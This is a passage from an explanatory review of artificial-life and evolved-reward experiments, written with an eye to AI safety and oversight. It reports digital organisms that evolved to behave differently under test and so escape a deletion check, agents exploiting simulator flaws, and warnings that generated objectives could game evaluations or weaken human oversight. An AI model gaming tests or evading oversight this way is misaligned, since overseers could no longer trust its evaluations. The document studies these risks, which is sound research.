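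In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes a series of adaptations that followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas the same parasite coexisted indefinitely with his original program. Later, a parasite of 51 instructions coexisted with the resistant programs, although 14 others of the same length could not.

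Ray also saw programs evolve that exploited the parasites, and he called them hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Cheats of 27 instructions followed, which sat between these programs and intercepted their jumps. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types".

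Ray built into Tierra the search that the parasite uses to find a copying routine, and his original program uses the same search for every jump. The search looks goal-directed because it succeeds wherever the routine lies within range. If it fails, though, Tierra records an error and ignores the jump, and the parasite does not move closer to a host or try another method. The resistance of the 79-instruction programs was overcome only when mutation produced a different parasite. That solution arose through selection over many generations, while each program continued to follow a fixed routine.

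### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Avida, a later system, also starts with a hand-written self-copying program, but it gives extra running time to programs that perform certain calculations. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) points out that these rewards come from outside the population. Avida's designers therefore set goals beyond survival, although they do not specify how a program should behave when someone tests it.

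One of its developers, Charles Ofria, ran into this problem while studying how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) tells the story without naming the software, but the rewards it describes match Avida's. To study resistance to mutation separately, Ofria wanted to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

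Copying rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because organisms now performed the rewarded calculations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, one lucky pass was enough until the next mutation. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors had.

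The first trick required only a rule to stop copying when certain inputs arrived, though Lehman and colleagues compare it to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. The organism did not need to represent the test or know what happened to fast copiers. The second trick is even weaker evidence of a goal, because an organism that performs calculations at random behaves no differently under test. Both tricks spread because the test deleted organisms without them. For the same reason, different behaviour under test does not by itself show that a more capable AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

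The story is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions, and they don't report how many of Ofria's populations evolved either trick. It is a real example of selection defeating a test, as it did with the imaginary company's flattery filter, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Avida's designers supplied the first self-copying program, so the ability to copy was designed. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest did nothing. In each round, called an epoch, the system paired the programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte program, ran it and split the result back into two. The run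 could change both programs, because each could overwrite its own bytes and its partner's. The system did not score, add or remove programs.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected a takeover by measuring how varied the individual bytes were and subtracting the soup's compressed size per byte. The result is close to zero for random bytes, which are varied but hard to compress. It is much higher when the soup is full of copies, because the repeated sequences compress well even if the individual bytes are just as varied.

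Self-copying programs were rarely present from the start. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped 1,000 runs after only 128 epochs, such programs had taken over in just three. Takeovers did not require random mutation, since about half the runs still produced one with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

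Two of the same researchers later helped to revise that conclusion. In *BFF* (2026), named after the programming language used in the experiment, Knierim, Versari and colleagues built a detector that could identify a single self-copying program before it spread. On average, the original process went through 5 million programs before producing one. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but random drawing took only 450,000 when the researchers made half the bytes instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to discover self-copying, though self-copying programs need it to spread.

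The choice of language also mattered. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, self-copying programs took over in nearly all runs within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copying program the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, while 25 bytes were enough in a variant they also tried. Neither SUBLEQ nor the variant produced a self-copying program from random code, even after billions of executions, although hand-written ones often took over when the researchers added them.

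Designers still influence whether copying begins, because they choose the instructions. BFF, for example, has an instruction that copies a byte from one place to another. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts program-based systems with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. In a cellular automaton, the self-copying structure has to contain more of its own copying machinery.

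The self-copying programs in BFF have no apparent goal. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues demonstrated one beside a block of zeros, and noted that the zeros were arbitrary because the program ignores what is next to it. It runs the same loop whatever it overwrites. More elaborate behaviour has since evolved in similar soups. *Tapes Together Strong* reports self-copying programs that settled on strategies that did not destroy others, even when they had to earn energy by solving tasks together. This is evidence that selection can favour cooperation, but it doesn't show that the programs have goals, because a program can also cooperate by following a fixed routine.

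### Parents that feed their offspring

In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), each evolving agent has a small neural network and can see its surroundings. The agents live on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grow. Each run starts with 2,000 agents with random networks, and the population cannot exceed 2,500.

An agent is born with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 units at every time step and another unit for every action except idling, and it dies when its energy falls below zero. Eating a plant provides 20 units. An adult with at least 85 units can use 30 of them to produce one child, which inherits a slightly altered copy of the parent's network. Childhood lasts 100 steps, but a newborn that acted at every step without eating would run out of energy after about 60.

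Agents can also feed a neighbour, which transfers a plant's worth of energy and brings the giver no direct benefit. Biologists explain how such behaviour can evolve with Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping should spread if

$$rb > c,$$

where $r$ is the genetic relatedness of the two individuals, $b$ is the benefit to the one receiving help and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Because a child in this world is almost a copy of its parent, $r$ is close to 1. Feeding one's child should therefore spread whenever the food helps the child more than its loss harms the parent.

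Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested this by making childhood harder. In different runs, children got less energy from food, often failed to eat or often failed to move. Each setting had 20 runs of 500,000 steps. When being fed was more valuable to children, agents fed others more often and favoured their own children more strongly. To correct for parents and children tending to be close together, the researchers compared how often agents fed their children with how often they faced them.

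The relationship was clear but loose. Differences in the benefit of being fed accounted for about 25% of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding, and 12% of the variation in how selective it was (both on a logarithmic scale). The estimate of the benefit is also imperfect, because it compares the lifespans of fed and unfed children, and children that live longer have more time to be fed.

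Nobody rewarded agents for feeding their children, and feeding them used up energy the parent needed to survive. A world whose only rules concern survival and reproduction can therefore produce agents that do not put their own survival first. However, the researchers supplied both the feeding action and a marker that identified an agent's own children, so only the timing of their use had to evolve.

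Feeding is the best candidate for a goal in these experiments because it depends on what the agent sees. But the agents have no memory and do not learn, and the researchers did not test whether a parent would find another route if something separated it from its child. The agents may simply feed any child straight ahead, which would often help the right one because children are born directly in front of their parents. When the researchers put newborns in random places and ran evolution again, the link between benefit and feeding weakened considerably, more than it did when they removed the marker.

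An anecdote in Lehman and colleagues' collection shows why the missing test matters. Some evolved networks ignored the objects they were given and alternated between eating and not eating. Because the experimenters had always presented food and poison in turn, the networks appeared to have learned which objects were safe to eat.

### Whether another run would turn out the same way

If repeated runs turn out alike, an overseer can study one population to predict what the next will do. Ecoffet and colleagues cite two studies of chance in digital evolution, by Taylor and Hallam (1998) and by Wagenaar and Adami (2004), but say this research was preliminary and did not address safety or control. They suggest running a population for a while, then copying the whole system several times and letting each copy continue with different random events. If the copies develop similarly, their shared history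 or the rules of the world largely determined the outcome, whereas if they diverge, later chance events mattered more. Comparing the copies with populations started from scratch would help separate the effects of history from those of the rules.

In Tierra, the general course of events was more repeatable than its timing. Ray conducted several long runs in which neither short nor long programs had an advantage. At first, programs of around 80 instructions dominated. The populations then changed abruptly, within one or two million instructions, to programs of about 400 to 800. But the first phase lasted anywhere from 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, so an overseer who knew the change was coming could still have misjudged its timing by a factor of eight.

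Rare outcomes are harder to predict. When Ray favoured large programs, their length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run it passed 23,000. In BFF, self-copying programs took over in 40% of runs with identical settings, so an overseer who watched five runs would see no takeover about 8% of the time and could wrongly conclude that such programs cannot arise. The programming language was a better predictor, since takeovers occurred in almost every Forth run and in none with SUBLEQ.

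### Small programs in simple worlds

None of these agents learns during its life, so the experiments provide little evidence about what learning agents would pursue. A 64-byte program also has very little room to represent an outcome and plan how to reach it, so its lack of goals is no reason to expect larger systems to lack them. Experiments in which rewards evolve are more informative about learning agents, because their agents do learn.

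The worlds are also artificially hospitable. Ray invented a machine language for Tierra partly because almost any mutation to ordinary machine code breaks the program, and partly to ensure that his organisms could not survive outside the simulator. But evolution does not always need a specially designed language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found several generations of self-copying programs using the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. Later generations replaced earlier ones because they copied memory more effectively.

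Innovation also tends to slow down or stop. Ray never saw the populations of programs 400 to 800 instructions long evolve much larger or smaller programs, although the mix of sizes within that range kept changing. In the preliminary runs of the feeding experiment, the agents' overall mix of actions hardly changed after 100,000 steps. One of Ray's runs lasted 15 billion instructions and produced a program that still only copied itself, though it copied three instructions in each pass through its loop, where his original had copied one.

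More computing power may not be enough to overcome this. Biological evolution can combine useful parts from different organisms, but Knierim and colleagues do not think the interactions in BFF model that process effectively. They consider finding a good computational version an open problem.

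## Experiments in which the agents' rewards evolve or are generated

Researchers have also built populations of agents that learn during their lifetimes, unlike the programs in Tierra and BFF. The reward functions that guide this learning vary from one agent to the next, so selection can act on part of an agent's goal, and the experimenters can record how that part changes. They also have to check the agents' behaviour, because an agent may learn to pursue something other than its reward.

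### Inherited evaluation networks

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Selection alone gives an individual almost nothing to learn from, since an animal killed by a predator cannot learn from the experience. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* describes their solution, which gives each agent two neural networks. The action network decides what the agent does. The evaluation network turns the agent's situation into a single number, which serves as the reward. An agent inherits starting weights for both networks, but learning changes only the action network.

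Selection keeps the evaluation networks that train agents to do useful things, as it did with the foragers that inherited a reward for being near water. An agent whose network happens to give high values near predators may learn efficiently, but it learns to approach them and gets eaten.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. *Learning and evolution* suggests why inherited rewards might help. Evolution selects on only one number per lifetime, the count of offspring, while an animal's senses supply information at every moment. That information is a very indirect measure of how well the animal is doing, but evolution may be able to convert it into a reward from which the animal can learn.

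The designers of such a system write the learning rule but not the preferences, so whatever an evaluation network comes to rate highly may be an undesigned goal. Researchers have to work out what that is from the network's weights or the agents' behaviour, because a population's survival rate is not enough to identify it.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

In the grid world of Singh, Lewis and Barto, the best reward function penalised thirst although drinking added nothing to fitness. Their definition of an optimal reward explains how this can happen. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* gives it in a slightly adapted form:

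$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle L(R),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h,E)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward function, $L(R)$ is an agent that learns to maximise it, and $E$ is the environment where the agent lives. As the agent learns, it produces a history $h$, and $F(h,E)$ is the fitness of that history. The optimal reward $R^*$ is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average. The original version of the formula also averages over a range of environments. The formula does not require $R^*$ to resemble $F$.

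An agent that could learn perfectly and instantly would need no reward other than fitness, but real agents have limited lives and learn by trial and error. For example, a forager might live for 100 days and have to discover how to find food. If its reward counts only meals, it has nothing to learn from until it finds food by accident after 60 days. It then eats one meal a day, for a total of 40. If its reward also favours movement, it explores more and finds food after 20 days. But it keeps moving needlessly for the rest of its life, which uses up a fifth of the energy in each meal, so it gains the equivalent of 80 × 0.8 = 64 meals.

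The reward for movement is therefore better for a forager with a short life. The two rewards would bring the same number of meals over 220 days, but over 1,000 days the simpler reward would bring 940 meals and the reward with movement only 784. Selection can favour a reward because it compensates for a weakness in the learner, and a later improvement in the learner can turn the same reward into a handicap. If a developer gave these foragers a faster learning algorithm, they would still be rewarded for moving.

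### Rewards selected for winning and losing

In some experiments, designers choose the final goal and let a search find a reward that leads to it. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate* did this for the video game Pong, with an agent that controlled the right-hand paddle. The researchers divided the screen into the area behind the left paddle, the area between the paddles and the area behind the right paddle. Each reward function assigned every area a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received while the ball was there, so there were eight possible functions. The researchers searched for the best function for winning points, for losing points and for keeping the ball in play. After each additional million training steps, they removed the worst-performing function for each goal.

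When the search selected for winning, it kept the reward function that gave a reward only when the ball was behind the opponent's paddle. When it selected for long rallies, it kept one that gave a reward when the ball was between the paddles or behind the opponent's. When it selected for losing, it kept the function that never gave a reward. The agent trained with that function lost every time because, without any reward, it could not learn to play Pong. Selection for losing had therefore produced an agent that was not aiming to lose. Several other functions produced agents that lost almost as reliably.

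Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) used a similar arrangement for agents that played Capture the Flag in teams. The result of a match is hard to learn from because it comes only at the end, so the researchers gave each agent internal rewards for events during the game. They tuned these rewards by population-based training, which trains many agents at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate* describes the aim of this work as the emergence of complex cooperative agents. The designers chose winning as the goal, and population-based training set how much each event counted towards it. Like the assistants that sought thanks, an agent with a large internal reward for some event might pursue that event even in a match where doing so no longer helped the team.

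### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, set no goal beyond survival and reproduction. Their work continues a line of research that began with robots. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolved reward functions and learning settings in virtual agents that took turns controlling a few robots.

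Kanagawa and Doya's agents are circles that move around a flat simulated world and eat by touching food. Eating adds energy, while living and moving use it up. An agent with little energy is more likely to die, and one with plenty is more likely to have a child. The child receives 40% of the parent's energy and a slightly mutated copy of its reward function, but it starts with a random neural network, so it has to learn all its behaviour for itself. The reward at each step is

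$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|,$$

where $n$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $|a|$ is the strength of its movement. Only the two weights, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$, evolve. Both start close to zero, so the first agents have almost nothing to pursue.

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4 out of a maximum of 10. The agents had evolved a reward for eating from the rules of birth and death alone.

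Movement costs energy, so Kanagawa and Doya expected its reward weight to become negative. It became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in two. They guess that a reward for movement makes newborn agents explore before they have found any food, even though it makes experienced agents waste energy. Their agents would then resemble the short-lived forager above. But they did not test this guess, and chance could also explain the result. Mutations alone can push a weight away from zero in either direction, so a split of three runs to two would be roughly as expected if selection had no effect on the movement weight. Another version of the world, where the food moved from corner to corner, provides better evidence of selection. The weight there was mostly negative in all five runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if positive and negative weights were equally likely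 in each run.

Rewards hardly evolved where food was plentiful. In a smaller world with denser food, agents lived for about 120,000 steps on average, compared with about 6,300 in the standard one. The food weight rarely became large, and the movement weight showed no clear pattern. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, since agents found enough to eat whatever their reward. Comfortable environments therefore pose a different problem for overseers than harsh, competitive ones, because selection does little to remove whatever odd rewards the agents start with.

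### Fear of predators and attraction to pits

A year later, Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added a second species that hunted the first. The reward function gained two more weights:

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}.$$

Here $m$ is the strength of movement as a fraction of its maximum, and $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 to 1. If $w_{\text{pred}}$ is negative, a prey animal's reward falls as a predator approaches, which Kanagawa and Doya call fear. Prey have to inherit this fear because they cannot learn it from being eaten.

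Fear dominated in three of the five standard runs. In the other two, most prey had a positive weight, so their reward rose as a predator came closer. Those prey also had a strong reward for being near one another, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups reduced each animal's need to avoid predators by itself.

Two families of prey with different rewards lived side by side in one run. Members of one family gathered in large groups, while members of the other spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. Each family's behaviour matched its inherited rewards, which is some evidence that the agents had learned to pursue them. The fearful family was in the minority until between 8 and 9 million steps, when it overtook the other. Someone who inspected the population at 7 million steps would have correctly identified what most prey pursued, but that finding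 would have been out of date by 9 million steps.

Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with stationary pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss because agents needed 20 to 30 to reproduce. They expected that agents might come to fear the pits, but in all five reported runs, the agents evolved a reward for being near the pits. This was probably because food built up there, so agents that approached ate more.

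Attraction to pits is the best candidate for an undesigned goal in these simulations. Because it is part of the reward, it would persist if someone moved the food elsewhere, until selection changed its weight. An agent that approached pits only because it had found food there could learn to stop within its lifetime. Nobody has tested this by moving the food. In one run, many agents died close to pits, but the food there might have attracted them even without the extra reward.

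When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators large mouths, which made hunting easier, the weight on eating sometimes became negative, so the predators' reward penalised each meal even though meals were their only source of energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that restraint stops predators from wiping out their prey. In a run that they left out of the main results, predators with a high reward for eating died out after the number of prey collapsed. However, large-mouthed predators might also catch enough prey by accident, in which case their reward for eating would matter little and could drift below zero. In either case, anyone who inferred from the reward what these predators needed to survive would have been wrong.

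These results come only from populations that survived. With the most plentiful food, for example, extinctions were so common that Kanagawa and Doya used just 5 of 13 runs. The populations that died out may have evolved different rewards, and those might be the ones safety researchers would most want to examine.

In both of Kanagawa and Doya's studies, an agent keeps the same reward for life, so a harmful reward disappears only as the agents that carry it leave fewer children. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, reward functions also change while the simulated creatures are alive and learning. The population abandoned, without outside intervention, a behaviour that its rewards had favoured at first but that proved harmful. Changing rewards during life could remove outdated goals much sooner, but it would also make inspecting agents at birth much less informative.

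### Reward functions written by a language model

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, replaced the random mutation of weights with a language model that writes reward functions as Python programs. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, maintains a population of pairs, each made up of a reward function $R_i$ and a policy $\pi_i$ that learned from that reward alone. A reward function can use the environment's state before and after an action, the action itself and some further measurements.

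The agents act in four simulated environments. One is a card table, where an agent can draw, play, pick up and discard cards, with room for one card in its hand and three on the table. The others are a cart with a pole attached, a one-legged hopper and a running robot called Cheetah. These three come with standard tasks, but Bolouri and colleagues discarded their rewards.

Each generation begins with training for the new policies, while policies that have survived from earlier generations stay as they are. The system then tests every policy on every reward function and records the results in a table called the cross-fitness matrix. The entry $F[i,j]$ is the score of policy $i$ on reward $j$. A pair survives if and only if

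$$F[i,i] = \max_k F[k,i] \quad\text{and}\quad F[i,i] > F[\text{rand},i].$$

The pair's policy must do at least as well on the pair's reward as any other policy, and better than random actions.

The survivors then become possible parents. A language model called the Planner receives their code, the matrix, and summary scores for the population's quality and diversity. It decides how many new rewards to request, chooses up to three parents for each, and describes the change in plain English. A separately prompted model, the Mutator, turns each description into a program. If the program does not run, the Mutator gets up to three more attempts. The agents in Habitats have no part in writing the rewards they learn from, unlike some language-model agents, which set their own tasks.

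### How one policy displaces another

A small invented example shows how the survival rule works. Suppose the population at the card table contains three pairs. The ascending reward pays for cards in rising order, and the matching reward pays for three equal cards. The even-steps reward pays for cards that rise by the same amount each time, such as 2, 4 and 6. Testing every policy on every reward gives these scores:

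| Policy | Ascending reward | Matching reward | Even-steps reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending policy | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Matching policy | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Even-steps policy | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matching and even-steps policies each have the highest score in their own column. But the even-steps policy also scores 9 on the ascending reward, while the policy trained on that reward scores only 6. Cards that rise in even steps are always in ascending order, and the even-steps policy happened to learn its task better in the time available. The system therefore deletes the ascending policy and its reward.

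The surviving agent arranges cards in ascending order, but only as a by-product of what it learned to do. Its high score in the ascending column measures that result and doesn't show that the agent aims at it. Testing for that aim would require changing the environment to separate ascending order from what the agent learned to do, for example by removing cards until even steps were impossible. Bolouri and colleagues kept the rules of each environment fixed, so their matrix cannot distinguish an aim from a by-product.

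Their measure of diversity uses the same matrix. They rescale each column so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Each policy then has a row of rescaled scores, $f_i$, and the dissimilarity of two policies is

$$1-\frac{f_i\cdot f_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|f_j\|}.$$

This is 0 if the two rows are proportional and 1 if the policies have no strengths in common. Diversity is the average over all pairs of policies, which is 0.71 in the example. If the ascending pair disappeared, diversity would rise to 1, although the population would contain fewer behaviours. Two policies that are each best on their own reward always score 1 when they are alone in the population, however small the difference between them. The measure is therefore hard to compare between populations of different sizes, and population size varied in these experiments.

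### What the Habitats runs produced

Bolouri and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones. One had no Planner and used the Mutator to vary each surviving reward. The other generated every new reward independently, without using any parents. They ran each system three times in each environment. Final diversity averaged 0.38 with the Planner, 0.22 without it and 0.16 with independent generation. The full system had the highest average in all four environments, but individual runs differed widely. At the card table, for example, its average was 0.67 (standard deviation 0.20), compared with 0.39 (standard deviation 0.27) without the Planner.

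The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the Planner receives the diversity score and instructions to explore more boldly when the score is low, while the simpler systems receive no such guidance. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured each system's diversity on the rewards that system generated, so the three figures do not share a common scale.

They tried to get around this with ten card tasks fixed before evolution began. From each system they took 15 surviving policies at random and trained a new agent to choose which of the 15 acted at each step. They compared it with an agent that had learned each task from scratch over 20,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the agent with policies from the full system had a win rate of 62%, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 53% without the Planner and 47% with independent generation. This is better evidence that the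 full system produced a more useful range of behaviour, though the advantage was modest and did not appear at 5,000 episodes. The tasks were also not very different from the evolved rewards. One required a card between two equal cards, and Habitats had independently generated a reward for almost the same pattern.

The rule that removed the ascending policy had a larger effect in one of the card runs, where a policy trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver displaced the specialists for four other rewards, including those for ascending order and consecutive numbers. The population's range of behaviours narrowed for a while, then widened again after the Planner and Mutator produced rewards that combined patterns with even numbers, prime numbers or divisibility. A second card run had a similar takeover later on, while a third had no pronounced takeover. Bolouri and colleagues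 credit the Planner with helping the population recover, but they don't report how populations without a Planner fared after a comparable takeover.

Whether these rewards count as undesigned depends on how much the prompts suggested. The paper's clearest example of a discovered behaviour is a Cheetah that learned to gallop backwards, but the description of Cheetah given to the models listed "running backward" as an example of an interesting objective. A better example is The Downward Stroller, which rewards moving the cart at a steady speed while the pole hangs straight down. The prompt for that environment suggested balancing or swinging the pole, and its users normally treat a hanging pole as failure.

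Bolouri and colleagues also tried different language models in the card game. Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest, produced a final diversity of 0.80, which was 62% higher than with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 110% higher than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They conclude that better models could produce broader populations. The pattern is not consistent, though, because these percentages imply that the newer Flash model produced less diversity than the older one.

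In Habitats, a reward can survive even if no person wants the behaviour it rewards. A reward for something pointless lasts as long as its policy can learn the behaviour and no other policy does it better. This is harmless in four small simulations. Bolouri and colleagues do not claim to have achieved unlimited open-ended evolution, and the limitations they list include the small number of environments and runs, and that only the rewards evolved. In their statement on responsible use, they warn that generating objectives automatically outside controlled simulations could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight. For any real-world use, they call for sandboxing, restricted permissions, independent evaluation, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to stop the system and undo its changes.

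### Readable code and evolved numbers

A person can read The Downward Stroller's reward and see that it favours a hanging pole and moderate speed, and penalises the ends of the track. Bolouri and colleagues make this easier by instructing the Mutator to keep programs simple and explain them in comments. But a language model also wrote the comments, and they may be wrong, so a reader still has to check the code. Reward programs may also keep a memory of earlier steps, which makes their effect harder to predict.

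Kanagawa and Doya's weights have clear labels, but their size is easy to misread. Suppose a prey animal has a weight of 5 on eating and −20 on predators. One meal adds 5 to its reward. One step with a predator at a closeness of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1, so five such steps cancel out a meal. Whether fear or hunger influences this animal more depends on how often it meets predators, which can't be read from the weights. An evaluation network like Ackley and Littman's is even harder to interpret, because none of its weights has to correspond to food or danger.

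Evolved numbers may also differ from run to run. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) reports three runs in which evolution adjusted the numbers that determine which behaviour controls a small robot. These numbers are not rewards, but they are just as hard to interpret. In all three runs, evolution gave obstacles less influence on the robot's avoidance reflex than the researchers' own setting of 0.9 would have. But the number that linked a neural network's bid for control to avoidance was 0.53 in one run, 0.31 in another and −0.81 in the third, so someone who had worked out its role in either of the first two runs would have misunderstood the third robot.

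Readable rewards let an overseer reject a dangerous objective before any agent trains on it. Finding out what the agent then learned can mean reading goals from a neural network, which is much harder than reading a reward function written in Python.

### What the designers still fixed

The designers of all these experiments decided which parts of the reward could change and what would make one reward outlast another, so the agents' goals were not left entirely to chance.

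| Study | What could vary | What the designers fixed | What made a reward last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | Weights of the evaluation network | The world and the method of learning | Survival and reproduction |
| *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* | Whether each of three screen areas paid 0 or 1 | The areas and the three goals | Success at a chosen goal |
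| Jaderberg and colleagues | Internal rewards for game events | The game and its rules | Winning matches |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Two weights in 2024, four in 2025 | What each weight applied to, and the rules of birth and death | Survival and reproduction |
| Bolouri and colleagues | The whole reward program | The environments, the prompts and the survival rule | Having the policy that did best on it |

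The list of things a reward can refer to is an especially tight limit on which rewards can arise. Kanagawa and Doya's prey could evolve to like or dislike predators, but they could not evolve a reward for resting in a corner, because no term in the formula measured position. An overseer of that population could list every possible reward in advance, even without knowing which would evolve. An overseer could not do this in Habitats, where a reward is a program and can depend on almost anything its author can express in terms of the environment.

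On the other hand, the language model in Habitats learned from human writing, and its prompts asked for simple and interesting objectives. Its rewards resemble games that a person might invent, such as sorting cards or jumping on the spot. Random mutation has no bias towards what people find sensible, and it produced a reward for standing near pits. So Habitats, which has the widest choice of goals, has so far produced the more familiar ones. But this depends on the model and its prompts, and the survival rule does nothing to preserve either.

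## Self-play and generated environments

In the experiments on evolved rewards, the reward can change from one agent to the next. In self-play and generated environments, the reward rule usually stays fixed while the opponents or surroundings change. Those rewards express a designer's goals, so an undesigned goal would have to come from what the agents learn.

### How opponents set each other's problems

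In self-play, an agent's opponents are learning too. If a goalkeeper in a simulated football game always dives left, the striker learns to shoot right. The goalkeeper does badly until it learns to wait for the shot, and then the striker has to disguise its aim. The rules and rewards stay the same, but each improvement gives the other side a new problem. Researchers call this series of problems an autocurriculum. Because both sides improve together, neither spends long in matches that are hopeless or trivial.

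Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, studied this with a game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated world with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. They could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Hiders received a reward of 1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. For the first 96 of 240 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. Players were penalized for straying too far outside the play area, but they were not rewarded for using objects.

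At first, hiders ran away and seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, seekers learned to move a ramp to the fort and jump in. After another 10 million games, hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

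After 380 million games in total, seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. Baker and colleagues had thought the previous stage would be the last. The simulator allowed box riding because agents could push themselves along without standing on the ground, and a box they held moved with them. The hiders responded by locking the spare boxes before building their fort.

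The teams' rewards were a poor guide to these changes. They always add up to zero, so if both teams improve equally, neither team's average reward changes. The hiders' average kept falling after they had discovered how to stop the box riders, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues instead watched the agents and measured how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. They expect watching to become impractical as environments grow.

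The environment also affected which strategies appeared. When the walls varied from game to game, all six stages emerged, even with one agent on each team and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without interior walls, larger teams reached four stages, while teams of one reached only two.

### Whether building forts became a goal

Fort-building by the hiders in hide-and-seek fits the description of an instrumental strategy better than that of an undesigned goal. Nobody rewarded the hiders for building forts, but forts helped them stay out of sight, which was their assigned goal. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to change whether forts help with hiding and see whether the hiders still built them.

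Baker and colleagues came close to this in variants of the game where hiders could also earn reward by eating food, but only while all of them were hidden. In one, the food was in the middle of the play area, and the hiders built their forts around it. In others, the food kept disappearing and reappearing elsewhere in a central square. The hiders built a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth as long as those of the play area, but when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

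The third variant did not reward hiding, and the hiders had to stop the seekers from collecting food. They pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, and trapped them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a huge fort around the food.

In each variant, the agents used boxes in ways that served the reward, as we would expect if boxes were only a means. But the agents learned under the new rewards, so the comparison shows only which uses of boxes training discovers, not what hiders that had already learned to build forts would do if forts no longer hid them.

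When Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents to build a shelter around a cylinder, the agents learned slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training. This is weak evidence against a general attraction to building, but the researchers had first reset the network's last layer, which may have disrupted any such attraction.

The agents also exploited flaws in the simulator. Some hiders, for example, left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. The designers did not want this, but the agents were still pursuing the reward they had been given, so it is a specification problem.

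### Generated obstacle courses

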